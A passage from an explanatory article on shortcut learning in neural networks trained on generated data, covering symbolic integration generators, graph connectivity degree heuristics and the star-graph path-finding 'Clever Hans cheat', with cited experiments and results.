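4. Restricted to examples that G can output, the problem therefore has short certificates for both answers, which puts it in both NP and coNP.
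5. Now suppose the restricted problem were still NP-hard. A fast program could then translate any formula into an example that G can output, with the same answer. If the formula had no solution, the bits that make G output this example with the label "no" would be a short certificate of that fact. Every problem in NP would then have short certificates for "no" as well, so NP would equal coNP, which contradicts the assumption.

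For the rewritten queries, a certificate that A is not contained in B consists of the labelled seed and the list of rewrites that turned it into this pair. A pair of queries from another source may not have such a history.

A problem that is "easier" in this technical sense can still be hard. Factoring, for example, can be phrased as a yes-or-no problem that lies in both NP and coNP, yet much of modern encryption depends on its being hard. The model never sees the certificate used in the proof, and recovering the random bits from the finished example may be as hard as solving the problem directly. So the theorem does not imply that every dataset contains a simple shortcut, or that training will find one if it exists. The majority vote and the block of eight clauses are cases where a simple shortcut does exist.

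The easier problem may still be useful. A company that wants to speed up its own database needs correct answers only for the queries its staff write, and a good generator may cover all of them. But the theorem implies that a high score on generated examples is not evidence about the whole NP-hard problem.

The theorem applies only to fast generators, so it does not cover one that runs a slow solver on every example, although such a generator's examples will usually have to be small. The proof also assumes that every label is correct, and it covers only training on labelled examples. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster concluded more broadly that approaches which need a dense and uniform sample of a hard problem cannot solve it, because nobody can generate enough unbiased data. This is a plausible reading of the theorem and the experiment together, but a method that learns by proposing solutions and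 having a program check them does not need labels.

### Integrals made by differentiating the answer

The theorem is about yes-or-no problems, so it does not cover symbolic integration, but people who make training data for integration face the same choice. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, whereas the full description of the Risch algorithm, the standard algorithm for integration, takes more than 100 pages.

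Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to write down the integral of a given expression. They made their training data in three ways:

- **Forward:** write a random function and have SymPy, a free computer algebra program, integrate it. If SymPy fails, discard the function.
- **Backward:** write a random function, differentiate it, and use the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer.
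- **By parts:** take two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g. If the integral of f·G is already known, the rule for integration by parts gives the integral of F·g.

The forward method resembles labelling with a theorem prover, and the backward method resembles planting a solution. The two methods produce questions and answers of different lengths, which Lample and Charton measured in tokens, here single symbols such as an operator or a digit. Forward questions averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50. Backward questions averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21, because differentiating an expression usually makes it longer.

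The backward method also almost never produces some simple questions. For example, the integral of x³ sin(x) is −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), which has 15 operators. A random generator is very unlikely to generate exactly this expression, and therefore the short question that it answers.

Each model did very well on held-out questions from its own generator, but the forward and backward models did badly on each other's questions. The figures below show the percentage of questions for which at least one of the model's 50 best candidate answers was correct.

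| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Lample and Charton's explanation is that a model trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is false for forward data. This makes "the answer is shorter than the question" a near-invariant of the backward data. The by-parts results fit this explanation. By-parts questions, like forward ones, are short and tend to have longer answers, and the forward model does much better on them than the backward model.

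Nobody varied answer length by itself, though, and the 17.2% has another possible cause. The longest question in the forward training data had 69 tokens, while the average backward question had 70. Many backward test questions were therefore longer than any in the forward model's training data, and the model might have failed on them even if their answers had been a familiar length.

SymPy could integrate every question in the forward model's training data, yet the model solved some backward questions on which SymPy fails. This exact invariant reflected a limit of the labelling program, and the model did not fully reproduce that limit.

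The choice of generator also affects comparisons with other software. On 500 backward questions, a model's single best answer was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.0% for Mathematica with a 30-second limit per question. Lample and Charton used backward questions because the forward set contains only integrals that a computer algebra system has already solved. But the backward test questions had the same regularities as the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage that Mathematica, having no training data, could not share.

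Mixing all three generators removed the large gaps in the table. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether this fixed the overfitting or "simply encodes both sets of patterns". The held-out tests cannot show which is true, because their examples come from the same three generators.

### Small changes that break the integrator

Welleck, West and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, used their own questions to test the published model trained on all three generators. They could check its answers automatically by differentiating them.

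The first tests used simple functions whose coefficients lay between 0 and 100, a range the training data covered. The model's best answer was always right for functions of the form k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x), but it was wrong 45.5% of the time for k₁x⁴² and 28.2% of the time for k₁ cos(k₂x). It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ as the integral of 88x⁴², instead of (88/43)x⁴³. The model had apparently learned to divide reliably by 2, as integrating k₁x requires, but not by 43.

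Welleck and colleagues also altered questions from the original validation set that the model had solved. They multiplied the function in each by a whole number from 1 to 100, which should only multiply the answer by the same number. The model failed on 16.3% of the altered questions.

The model did worse on sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate two functions separately should be able to integrate their sum. When Welleck and colleagues added two simple functions that the model had integrated correctly, it failed on 29.2% of sums of functions with varied coefficients and on 84.9% of sums of powers of x. It also failed on 79.2% of sums of four validation questions it had solved. Length alone cannot explain this last result, because they used only short validation questions to keep the sums no longer than the training examples.

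Other tests used problems that broke known regularities of the generator more directly. The training expressions had at most 15 operators. On new questions from the same generating process, the model failed on 1.6% with up to 15 operators, 10.7% with 20 and 59.2% with 35. In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, 99.4% of the positive integers were between 1 and 100. The model failed almost every time on exponential and trigonometric functions with much larger coefficients.

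These failures do not all have the same explanation. The limit of 15 operators is an exact invariant of the generator's settings, and the small integers are a near-invariant, but the model also fails on 88x⁴², which violates neither. Welleck and colleagues suggest that the space of expressions is so large that even tens of millions of examples cover any one type of question thinly, so many rules fit the examples but fail on questions that lie between them. The held-out test covers the space just as thinly, so it seldom includes questions similar to one the model gets right.

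A better search for answers would not have helped, because the model gave wrong answers a higher probability than correct ones. The model builds its candidates symbol by symbol, so a search could miss a good one. To test whether this caused the errors, Welleck and colleagues collected 500 candidates for each simple function. When the model's best answer was wrong, it typically had a probability above 0.9, while correct answers were often near the bottom of the list.

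### Integration since 2022

Later work on generators has confirmed some of these regularities and tried to remove them. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) finds that all three of Lample and Charton's methods produce many similar questions. A large dataset may therefore have little variety, and near-copies of training questions can end up in the test set. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) reports that the old generators produce long questions with short answers or short questions with long answers, but not questions and answers of equal length.

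The same research group based two new generators on classical theory. One writes an expression with unspecified coefficients, uses the Risch algorithm to find which coefficients make it integrable, and fills those in. This adds kinds of questions that random differentiation rarely produces. But the answer is still determined before the question is generated, so a dataset made this way needs the same scrutiny as the older ones.

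*LADDER* (2025) trains a language model to solve difficult integrals without needing known answers. The model writes variants of an integral and practises on them by reinforcement learning, with a numerical check of each answer instead of a label. For each question the model still got wrong from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, the method generated about 800 more variants and trained the model on them. A question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point in this extra training, which is a more generous standard than a single attempt. The method doesn't need a generator that starts from the answer, but its training examples still depend on which variants the model writes.

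General-purpose language models now do much of the work that needed a specialised network in 2019. They learn from a vast mixture of text instead of a single generator's output, so the regularities in their training data are much harder to list. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that these models now write out the steps of an integration, without any check that the steps are correct.

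In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) gave such models a test broadly similar to Welleck and colleagues'. They started with 100 university-level problems, 30 of them integrals, and changed each in ways meant to preserve the method of solution, such as adding symbolic constants, inserting large numbers, or multiplying by complicated expressions that equal 1. The models' average success rate was 74.6% on the originals and 46.8% on the full set of 35,368 problems.

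The stronger models' scores fell much less. Without running code, GPT-4o fell from 40% to 16.8%, while o4-mini fell from 95% to 78.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 94% to 78.3%. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may well lose even less.

Some of the loss also comes from added difficulty. SymPy, which has no training data to overfit, solved all of the original problems but only 39.2% of the full set. Its perfect score on the originals is partly an artefact, because Shalyt and colleagues used computer algebra to validate those problems when choosing them. The best language models solved about twice as much of the full set as SymPy, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised familiar forms.

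## Graph connectivity learned by counting neighbours

Satisfiability and integration problems are hard to solve, so a fast generator has to restrict which ones it produces. Graph connectivity is easy enough that a short program can label any example almost instantly, so the generator can produce problems completely at random and still label every one correctly. But random problems also have regularities, and transformers trained on them learned to rely on one.

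A *graph* is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if there is a route between them along the edges. The task is to work out which pairs of nodes are connected. A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its *degree* is the number of neighbours it has.

### The intended solution

The intended solution uses the graph's adjacency matrix, A, a square table with one row and one column for each node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. Here the diagonal entries are also 1, as if every node were its own neighbour. For four nodes in a chain, 1–2–3–4, the rows of A are 1100, 1110, 0111 and 0011.

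Multiplying A by itself counts routes. The entry for i and j in Aᵏ is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps, where each step either crosses an edge or stays put. The row for node 1 changes as follows:

| Power | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Node 4 is three steps away, so its entry stays at 0 until the third power. In general, the power must be at least the graph's *diameter*, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. At that power and above, every connected pair has a non-zero entry. The entry for an unconnected pair is 0 in every power.

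### Why degree is a good clue

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. Each of the 190 possible edges was present with probability 0.08, independently of the others. On average, such a graph has about 15 edges, and each node has about 1.5 neighbours.

Suppose two nodes in such a graph have four neighbours each but no edge between them. There are only 18 other nodes, so the two share a neighbour 67% of the time. When they don't, there is a 74% chance that an edge links a neighbour of one to a neighbour of the other. If routes through one further node are included, the two are connected at least 96% of the time. By contrast, about a fifth of nodes have no neighbours and so are connected to nothing.

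"If both nodes have many neighbours, they are connected" is therefore a near-invariant of the training data. The rule can fail because the generator can produce any graph on 20 nodes. Ye and colleagues trained their standard transformers on a billion graphs, of which about three would by chance have consisted of two separate ten-node chains, one of the two kinds of graph they used as a test.

### Two chains and two cliques

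The networks had two layers, read the adjacency matrix and gave an answer for every pair of nodes at once. Ye and colleagues scored them by exact match, which counts a graph as correct only if the answers for all its pairs are right. The score was almost perfect on held-out random graphs, but fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is a neighbour of every other). Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

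Both test graphs probe for the degree rule by violating the constraint it depends on. In the two cliques, all 20 nodes have nine neighbours. A rule that uses only degrees therefore gives the same answer for all 190 pairs, although 90 are connected and 100 are not. In the two chains, every node has two neighbours except the four ends, which have one. The rule therefore gives the same answer for any two inner nodes, whether they belong to the same chain or to different ones.

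The chains are a cleaner test than the cliques. The chains have 18 edges, close to the training average, whereas the cliques have 90, so a network might fail on the cliques only because it was never trained on such dense graphs. Under exact match, a single wrong pair fails the whole graph, so a score near zero does not imply that most pairs were classified incorrectly.

The networks can't have been using neighbour counts alone, either. Many training graphs contain two nodes that are joined only to each other. Each is connected to its partner but not to the graph's other one-neighbour nodes, and neighbour counts don't distinguish between them. A network therefore has to follow some edges to get almost every random graph completely right, so these networks must have learned a mixture of the intended solution and the shortcut.

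### How far a network can see

To explain the mixture, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. Each of its layers keeps everything the previous layers computed and adds new columns beside it, which makes the calculation easier to trace. If h is the table of numbers entering a layer and W is the layer's weights, the new columns are

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h,

where n is the number of nodes, hᵀ is h with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first layer receives h = [I, A], the identity matrix I (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) next to the adjacency matrix.

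Now set W to the identity. Nothing is negative, so ReLU has no effect, and apart from the factor 1/n the new columns are

(I + A²)[I, A] = [I + A², A + A³].

One layer takes A to A³ because h appears three times in the formula. The next layer does the same to A³, giving A⁹. After L layers the network reaches A raised to the power 3ᴸ, so it can be right about every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. One layer would be enough for the four-node chain, which has diameter 3.

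Ye and colleagues also proved that 3ᴸ is the limit if no weight is negative and the graph has enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers). Any such network gets some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 wrong. If the network never links unconnected nodes at any layer, information can travel at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses a pair that is 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart. If it does link two unconnected nodes in some graph, only a small part of that graph causes the mistake. The network then repeats the mistake in a new graph that contains that part and a separate chain of length 3ᴸ + 1.

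In experiments, simplified networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 steps apart with three, and unreliable beyond that. Their weights could be negative. A standard two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit.

### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a sensible network should treat all nodes alike. Ye and colleagues showed that, if every layer does this and no weight is negative, each n-by-n block of the weights must have the form

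aI + bJ,

where J is the matrix with 1 in every position. This is because a matrix that stays the same under every renumbering can have only one value on the diagonal and one value everywhere else. The networks they trained came close to this form without being forced to.

The first term lets a layer multiply A by A, which extends routes along edges, so Ye and colleagues call it the algorithmic channel. The second term, the heuristic channel, produces A J A, whose entry for nodes i and j is dᵢ · dⱼ, the product of their degrees (counting each node as its own neighbour). In the two cliques, this product is 10 × 10 = 100 for every pair, including pairs in different cliques.

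Training can strengthen either channel. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability the network gives to i and j being connected, and let Dᵢⱼ be how much their score rises when the heuristic channel grows slightly. Averaged over the training graphs, the loss then changes in proportion to

(sum of Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs) − (sum of Dᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ over connected pairs).

If this is positive, training weakens the heuristic channel. Unconnected pairs push training to weaken it because the channel wrongly raises their scores. Connected pairs push training to strengthen it, but their effect is scaled by (1 − p)/p, which shrinks as the network's predicted probability p approaches 1. The factor is 9 when p is 0.1 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

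Early in training, the network's predictions are uncertain for almost every pair of nodes, so both channels grow. This phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps in a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs. After that, the algorithmic channel has learned the connected pairs within its range, so those pairs have little further effect on training. If few connected pairs lie beyond that range, the unconnected pairs have a larger effect than they do, and the heuristic channel shrinks.

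If a connected pair is more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the algorithmic channel gives it a score of 0, however long training lasts. Only the heuristic channel can raise that score, so training on these pairs keeps strengthening the heuristic channel.

In CoinRun, the shortcut could at best match the intended solution's score. Here, any version of the intended solution that a two-layer network can carry out misses the distant pairs. Adding some degree counting lowers the loss, so training pushes the network towards a mixture of the intended solution and degree counting.

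The theory doesn't predict how many distant pairs are too many, so the threshold still has to be found by experiment. Under the theorem, the heuristic channel vanishes if the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones where training settles, but whether they do depends on the network's probabilities at that point.

### A failure of learning, not of capacity

A two-layer network of the simplified kind can handle distances of up to 3² = 9. The two ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, so the network could have solved the two-chain graphs perfectly. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the random training graphs with connected nodes ten or more steps apart, which taught the network to count neighbours. The network then also counted neighbours on graphs where this was unnecessary.

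### Training on fewer kinds of graph

The remedy is therefore to leave out every training graph whose diameter is above 3ᴸ. In the one-layer network, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights (measured by their squares) to nearly 100%. It also worked for standard two-layer transformers. When Ye and colleagues trained one only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

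The filter doesn't have to remove every graph that is too hard. With a small proportion of these mixed into the training data, the one-layer network still got every two-chain graph right, as long as the algorithmic channel kept more than roughly 90% of the weights. That figure is a share of the weights, so it doesn't mean that 10% of the training graphs can be too hard.

Filtering too strictly also hurts performance. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks, whose limit is 3, on graphs with a maximum diameter of 2, 3 or 4. With a maximum of 2, the networks handled shorter chains but failed on longer ones within their limit. With a maximum of 4, they struggled with both. A maximum of 3 worked best, so the training data needs graphs at the limit but few beyond it.

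This could explain why adding layers did not help in the original experiment. Three layers can handle distances of up to 27, and no two nodes in a 20-node graph can be more than 19 steps apart, so every training graph was within the network's capacity. If capacity were all that mattered, the heuristic channel should have faded. But none of the graphs came close to the limit of 27. Experiments showed that graphs at the limit are necessary, but the theorems do not predict this, so the theory accounts for the two-layer failure better than for the failure of deeper networks.

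Narrowing the training data improved generalisation here, whereas CoinRun agents generalised better when the data was made more varied by randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels. The two cases differ in whether the network could learn the intended behaviour from the unusual examples. An agent that can reach the end of a level can also learn to reach a coin in the middle, so levels with a moved coin reward the intended behaviour. Graphs that require a ten-step route reward guessing, because a two-layer network can't follow a route that long. Before adding harder examples to break a shortcut, it is worth checking that the model can solve them in the intended way.

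### Chains of implications

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues had already found a degree shortcut in 2024, in a transformer given graphs as text (*How Far Can Transformers Reason?*). The task was to combine implications, such as inferring "a implies c" from "a implies b" and "b implies c". Each implication is a directed edge between two statements, so a implies c if a path leads from a to c.

The transformer had about 10 million parameters, and the graphs had 24 nodes and 24 randomly placed edges. In half of the examples, a route of one to four steps led from the first node to the second, and in the other half, the two nodes were unconnected. The trained model classified about 80% of the pairs correctly, including every connected pair but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

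Abbe and colleagues then tested the model on graphs of the same size made entirely of cycles. Every node in a cycle has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so degrees can't be used to tell whether two nodes are connected. The two nodes were either opposite each other in one cycle or in two separate cycles half as long. The model answered "connected" every time and so scored 50%, even when the nodes were only two steps apart.

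A simple rule reproduces most of this behaviour. It answers "not connected" if the first node has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. This rule scores about 82% on the original examples, slightly more than the transformer. When the transformer answered "not connected", the rule almost always gave the same answer. The rule's "not connected" answers are always correct, because no route can leave a node without outgoing edges or reach one without incoming edges. Its mistakes are all unconnected pairs that it labels "connected".

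Training on cycles from the start would remove the shortcut, but it makes the task much harder to learn. A model of the same size failed to learn to distinguish one 14-node cycle from two seven-node cycles in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. When Abbe and colleagues mixed in smaller cycles, the model began to make progress on the large ones within 30,000 steps. Ye and colleagues removed examples that were too hard and Abbe and colleagues added easier ones, but both changes gave the model more examples it could learn from.

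### Large language models

The remedy depends on knowing what a network can compute. For a two-layer transformer that reads an adjacency matrix and answers in a single pass, the limit is a distance of 9. Nobody has a comparable figure for a large language model, which learns from text of all kinds and can write out intermediate steps. Ye and colleagues deliberately left written reasoning out of their analysis. By writing out its reasoning, a model can search a graph one step at a time, and the distance it can cover no longer depends only on its number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how a transformer learns a search that gives unexplored nodes priority over backtracking.

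There is some evidence of degree counting in older language models. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that models judged connectivity by counting how often the text mentioned each node. For *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, they wrote 120 questions about the two ends of a chain, which are connected but rarely mentioned, and 120 about nodes in separate dense groups, which are often mentioned but not connected. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with five styles of prompt.

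| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Dense groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| With solved examples | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| With examples that show reasoning | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| Asked to reason, no examples | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Majority of five reasoned answers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% |

The correct answer was "yes" for every chain and "no" for every pair of dense groups, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would do well on one set and badly on the other. This probably explains the odd fourth row. Averaging the scores on the two sets cancels out this tendency, but for four of the five prompts the average is still 18 to 24 percentage points below the score on ordinary graphs. Counting mentions would explain the drop, but so would distance, at least for the chains, because the ends of a chain are as far apart as its nodes can be.

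Newer models do much better on the ordinary graphs. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models the hardest connectivity questions from the same benchmark and required them to write out the route. OpenAI's o3-mini got 99% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 96%. Counting neighbours can't produce a route, so these models were not relying on it. However, most of the routes were only about two steps long.

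On graphs that needed searches hundreds of steps deep, the same models' accuracy collapsed, but for a different reason. Rameshkumar and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of R1's wrong "no path" answers. In 15 of them, R1 missed an edge partway along the route, even though the prompt listed that edge, and then followed the wrong branch without further errors.

Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, tested eight more recent models on networks of citations between real scientific papers. They built every group of connected papers by the same random procedure, so that a model had to search to tell whether two papers were connected. When the connecting route contained 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, scoring 83–87% across all question types on routes of up to 16 papers and 59% on routes of 32.

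The "no" answers seem to come from stopping the reasoning early. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% when it had to choose which of several papers was connected to the first. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, its score fell to 14% and it wrote roughly half as much before answering. By contrast, the small transformer that Abbe and colleagues trained answered "connected" unless a missing edge ruled it out.

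## Path-finding when the previous step is always given

The networks in the connectivity experiments answered all at once. Most language models instead use *next-token prediction*, writing one token at a time based on the problem and the tokens already written.

During training, the model usually doesn't write anything. It gets the problem and the first part of the correct answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. This method is called *teacher forcing*. For a problem p with the answer r₁, r₂, r₃, the loss is

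−[log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + log P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂)],

where P is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Teacher forcing is fast because a computer can calculate all the terms at the same time.

It also creates an invariant: in every training example, the part of the answer given to the model is correct. When the model generates an answer by itself, it has only its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong.

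### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task in which a model can exploit this invariant. A star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length, and the goal is the node at the end of one arm. The model gets the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is an example with two arms and five nodes on each path, the smallest size they used:

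```
          40 → 3 → 66 → 22   (goal)
        ↗
start 12
        ↘
          7 → 31 → 58 → 5
```

The edge list might read 3→66, 12→7, 58→5, 66→22, 12→40, 31→58, 40→3, 7→31. The correct answer is 12, 40, 3, 66, 22. With teacher forcing, the model has to make four predictions after the start node:

| Answer so far | Edges leaving the last node | Correct next node |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12→40, 12→7 | 40 |
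| 12, 40 | 40→3 | 3 |
| 12, 40, 3 | 3→66 | 66 |
| 12, 40, 3, 66 | 66→22 | 22 |

Only the first prediction involves a choice. After that, each node has exactly one possible successor, so the model can find the edge in the list and copy the node at its other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after the horse that got its answers from its questioner's cues. In training, the shortcut always works from the second prediction onwards, because the previous node the model is given is always on the arm that leads to the goal.

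The first prediction does depend on the goal. The easiest method is to work backwards from 22. The only edge into 22 comes from 66, the only edge into 66 comes from 3, and the only edge into 3 comes from 40, which is next to the start. The model has to do this internally before it writes 40.

A model that has learned only to copy has to guess the first node. With D arms, its guess is right with probability 1/D, and every later step then follows the chosen arm without error. The probability of a correct path is therefore

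(1/D) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/D,

however long the arms are.

This failure appears on the same type of problems the model trained on. Researchers had to move the coin to expose the shortcut in CoinRun, but here they only have to let the model write the whole answer itself. A held-out test that supplied the correct earlier nodes at each step could hide most of the problem. With two arms, the copying model would get (½ + 3)/4 = 87.5% of nodes right on five-node paths and about 97% on 20-node paths, even though it can complete only half of the paths by itself.

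### Why the first step is hard to learn

The intended solution has a lower loss than copying in this task, but only on the first node. A model that guesses among D arms has a loss of log D on that node, while the intended solution has a loss of zero. The training signal favouring the intended solution therefore comes from a single token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why this may not be enough. Suppose the model could use any of ten operations for each step back from the goal, and only one of them finds the preceding node. Getting from 22 to 40 takes three steps, so there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations. A combination with two correct operations usually gives the wrong first node, as does one with none, so the loss doesn't show which operations to keep. A 20-node path has 18 steps back, so there are 10¹⁸ combinations.

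The later nodes could have made this search much easier. Working backwards, the model needs one step to find 66 and two to find 3, so it could learn the method one step at a time. But once the model can copy these nodes from the edge list, predicting them no longer helps it learn to work backwards.

This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the search is far smaller if the model uses the same operation at every step. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model copies perfectly, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s). Parity is known to be hard to learn by small changes to the weights.

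### What the models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the larger pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a non-transformer network that updates a running memory as it reads.

All three models did about as well as guessing. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, the small transformer completed 49.8% of paths, GPT-2 Large 48.9% and Mamba 48.5%. With five arms, they scored between 19% and 20.2%. The models had reached perfect accuracy on their training graphs, presumably by memorising the first step of each one.

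To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a first node from a randomly chosen arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This test breaks the invariant, but it is not quite a constraint-violating probe, because no continuation from a wrong arm is correct.

The star-graph results don't fit the more familiar criticism of next-token prediction, which is that small errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If compounding had caused the 50% failure rate over four steps, accuracy over the 19 steps of a 20-node path would have been about 4%, but the small transformer scored 49.1%. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node and let the model write the rest, it rarely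 made a mistake, even on paths of length 40.

### Reversing the answer or hiding it

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in three ways. The table gives the percentage of answers GPT-2 Large got right for each graph shape, written as number of arms × number of nodes per path.

| Training | 2 × 5 | 2 × 20 | 5 × 5 | 10 × 5 | 20 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm (1/D) | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
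| Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Reversed answer | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

When the model had to write the path from the goal to the start, it solved every shape. Each node except the start has only one edge leading into it, so looking up one edge at a time gives the correct path in this direction. The model could therefore learn each step of the backward method when the answer included that step.

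For the last row, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with identical dummy tokens, a method they call "teacherless" training, so the model had nothing to copy from and had to predict the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned three of these five shapes, and its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal. Hiding the earlier nodes also made training harder. In most of the failures, including every shape they tried with Mamba, the model couldn't fit the training data.

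In the "first node only" row, the model had no later nodes to predict and so nothing to copy, but it could still only guess the first node. This shows that the cheat does not directly prevent a model from learning the first step, and it supports the view that the first node by itself provides too little signal.

### Excess supervision

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that next-token prediction during training caused the failure. They also conjectured that it would cause similar failures in tasks such as writing a story, where the writer has to plan the ending before writing the beginning. They did not test this on stories, and they acknowledged that the failure might not extend to ordinary text.

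In two papers, Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto disputed the conclusion. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and looked for other causes, one of which was overfitting. Even the smallest shape allows more than 10¹⁷ problems with 100 labels, so training almost never pairs the same graph with two different goals. The model can then learn accidental patterns that link the graph to the answer without using the goal.

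Another cause was the random order of the edges. In a standard language model, each position can read only earlier positions, so joining two edges requires a different rule depending on which comes first. Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution, but none of the standard models he trained learned one when the edges were fully shuffled. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the problem in both directions before writing the answer from left to right, learned the three-arm task in 5 of 11 runs. It was trained with ordinary teacher forcing, on the same graphs repeated with different goals.

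Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went further by getting standard models to learn the task. He argues that the original training gives too much supervision. Because the model always receives the correct previous node as input, it can produce most of the answer by copying edges, which leaves only one token to train path-finding.

He trained small transformers from scratch on 100 million freshly generated examples. He used only as many labels as there were nodes and placed the start and goal before the edge list. The models still failed on graphs of just nine nodes, but each of the following changes let them learn at least some small graphs.

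| Change in training | Can the model still copy the next node? |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some earlier nodes of the answer | only where the previous node is intact |
| Rank all the remaining nodes by how soon they come | yes, but not the nodes after it |
| Train on arms with side branches, test on star graphs | not at every step |
| Let the goal be any node on the arm | yes |
| Mix arms of different lengths | yes |

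The last two changes are the most informative, because they leave the cheat fully available. If the goal can be anywhere on an arm, it is sometimes only one step beyond the first node, so the model has to look back along just one edge. It can then learn to look back along two edges, and so on. The shorter problems let the model learn the intermediate steps that copying had made useless in the original task. Similarly, in the connectivity experiments, adding small cycles helped a transformer learn about larger ones.

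Removing the cheat is therefore not enough for the model to learn the task, since training on the first node alone removes it and still fails. Nor is removing it necessary, because varying the goal can succeed with the cheat still in place. Bachmann and Nagarajan's point about lost supervision still holds, since every successful change gives the model some other way to learn to trace an arm. But the results contradict a general claim that next-token prediction cannot teach this kind of lookahead, a claim Frydenlund calls "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

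All of his remedies worked less well as the graphs grew, and ranking the remaining nodes is no longer pure next-token prediction. Results also depended on details unrelated to planning. Hu and colleagues had found that moving the goal along the arm did not help. When Frydenlund repeated the change under the original conditions, with a fixed set of graphs and 100 labels, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so someone who tried it once or twice could easily have concluded that it never works.

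Frydenlund also asked models to write intermediate notes before the answer. In one version, the notes paired the first node of each arm with its last node. The models correctly listed the first nodes and the last nodes but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Matching them doesn't require choosing between arms, so he concluded that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, and that we can learn little about planning from the task.

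### A graph with nothing to copy

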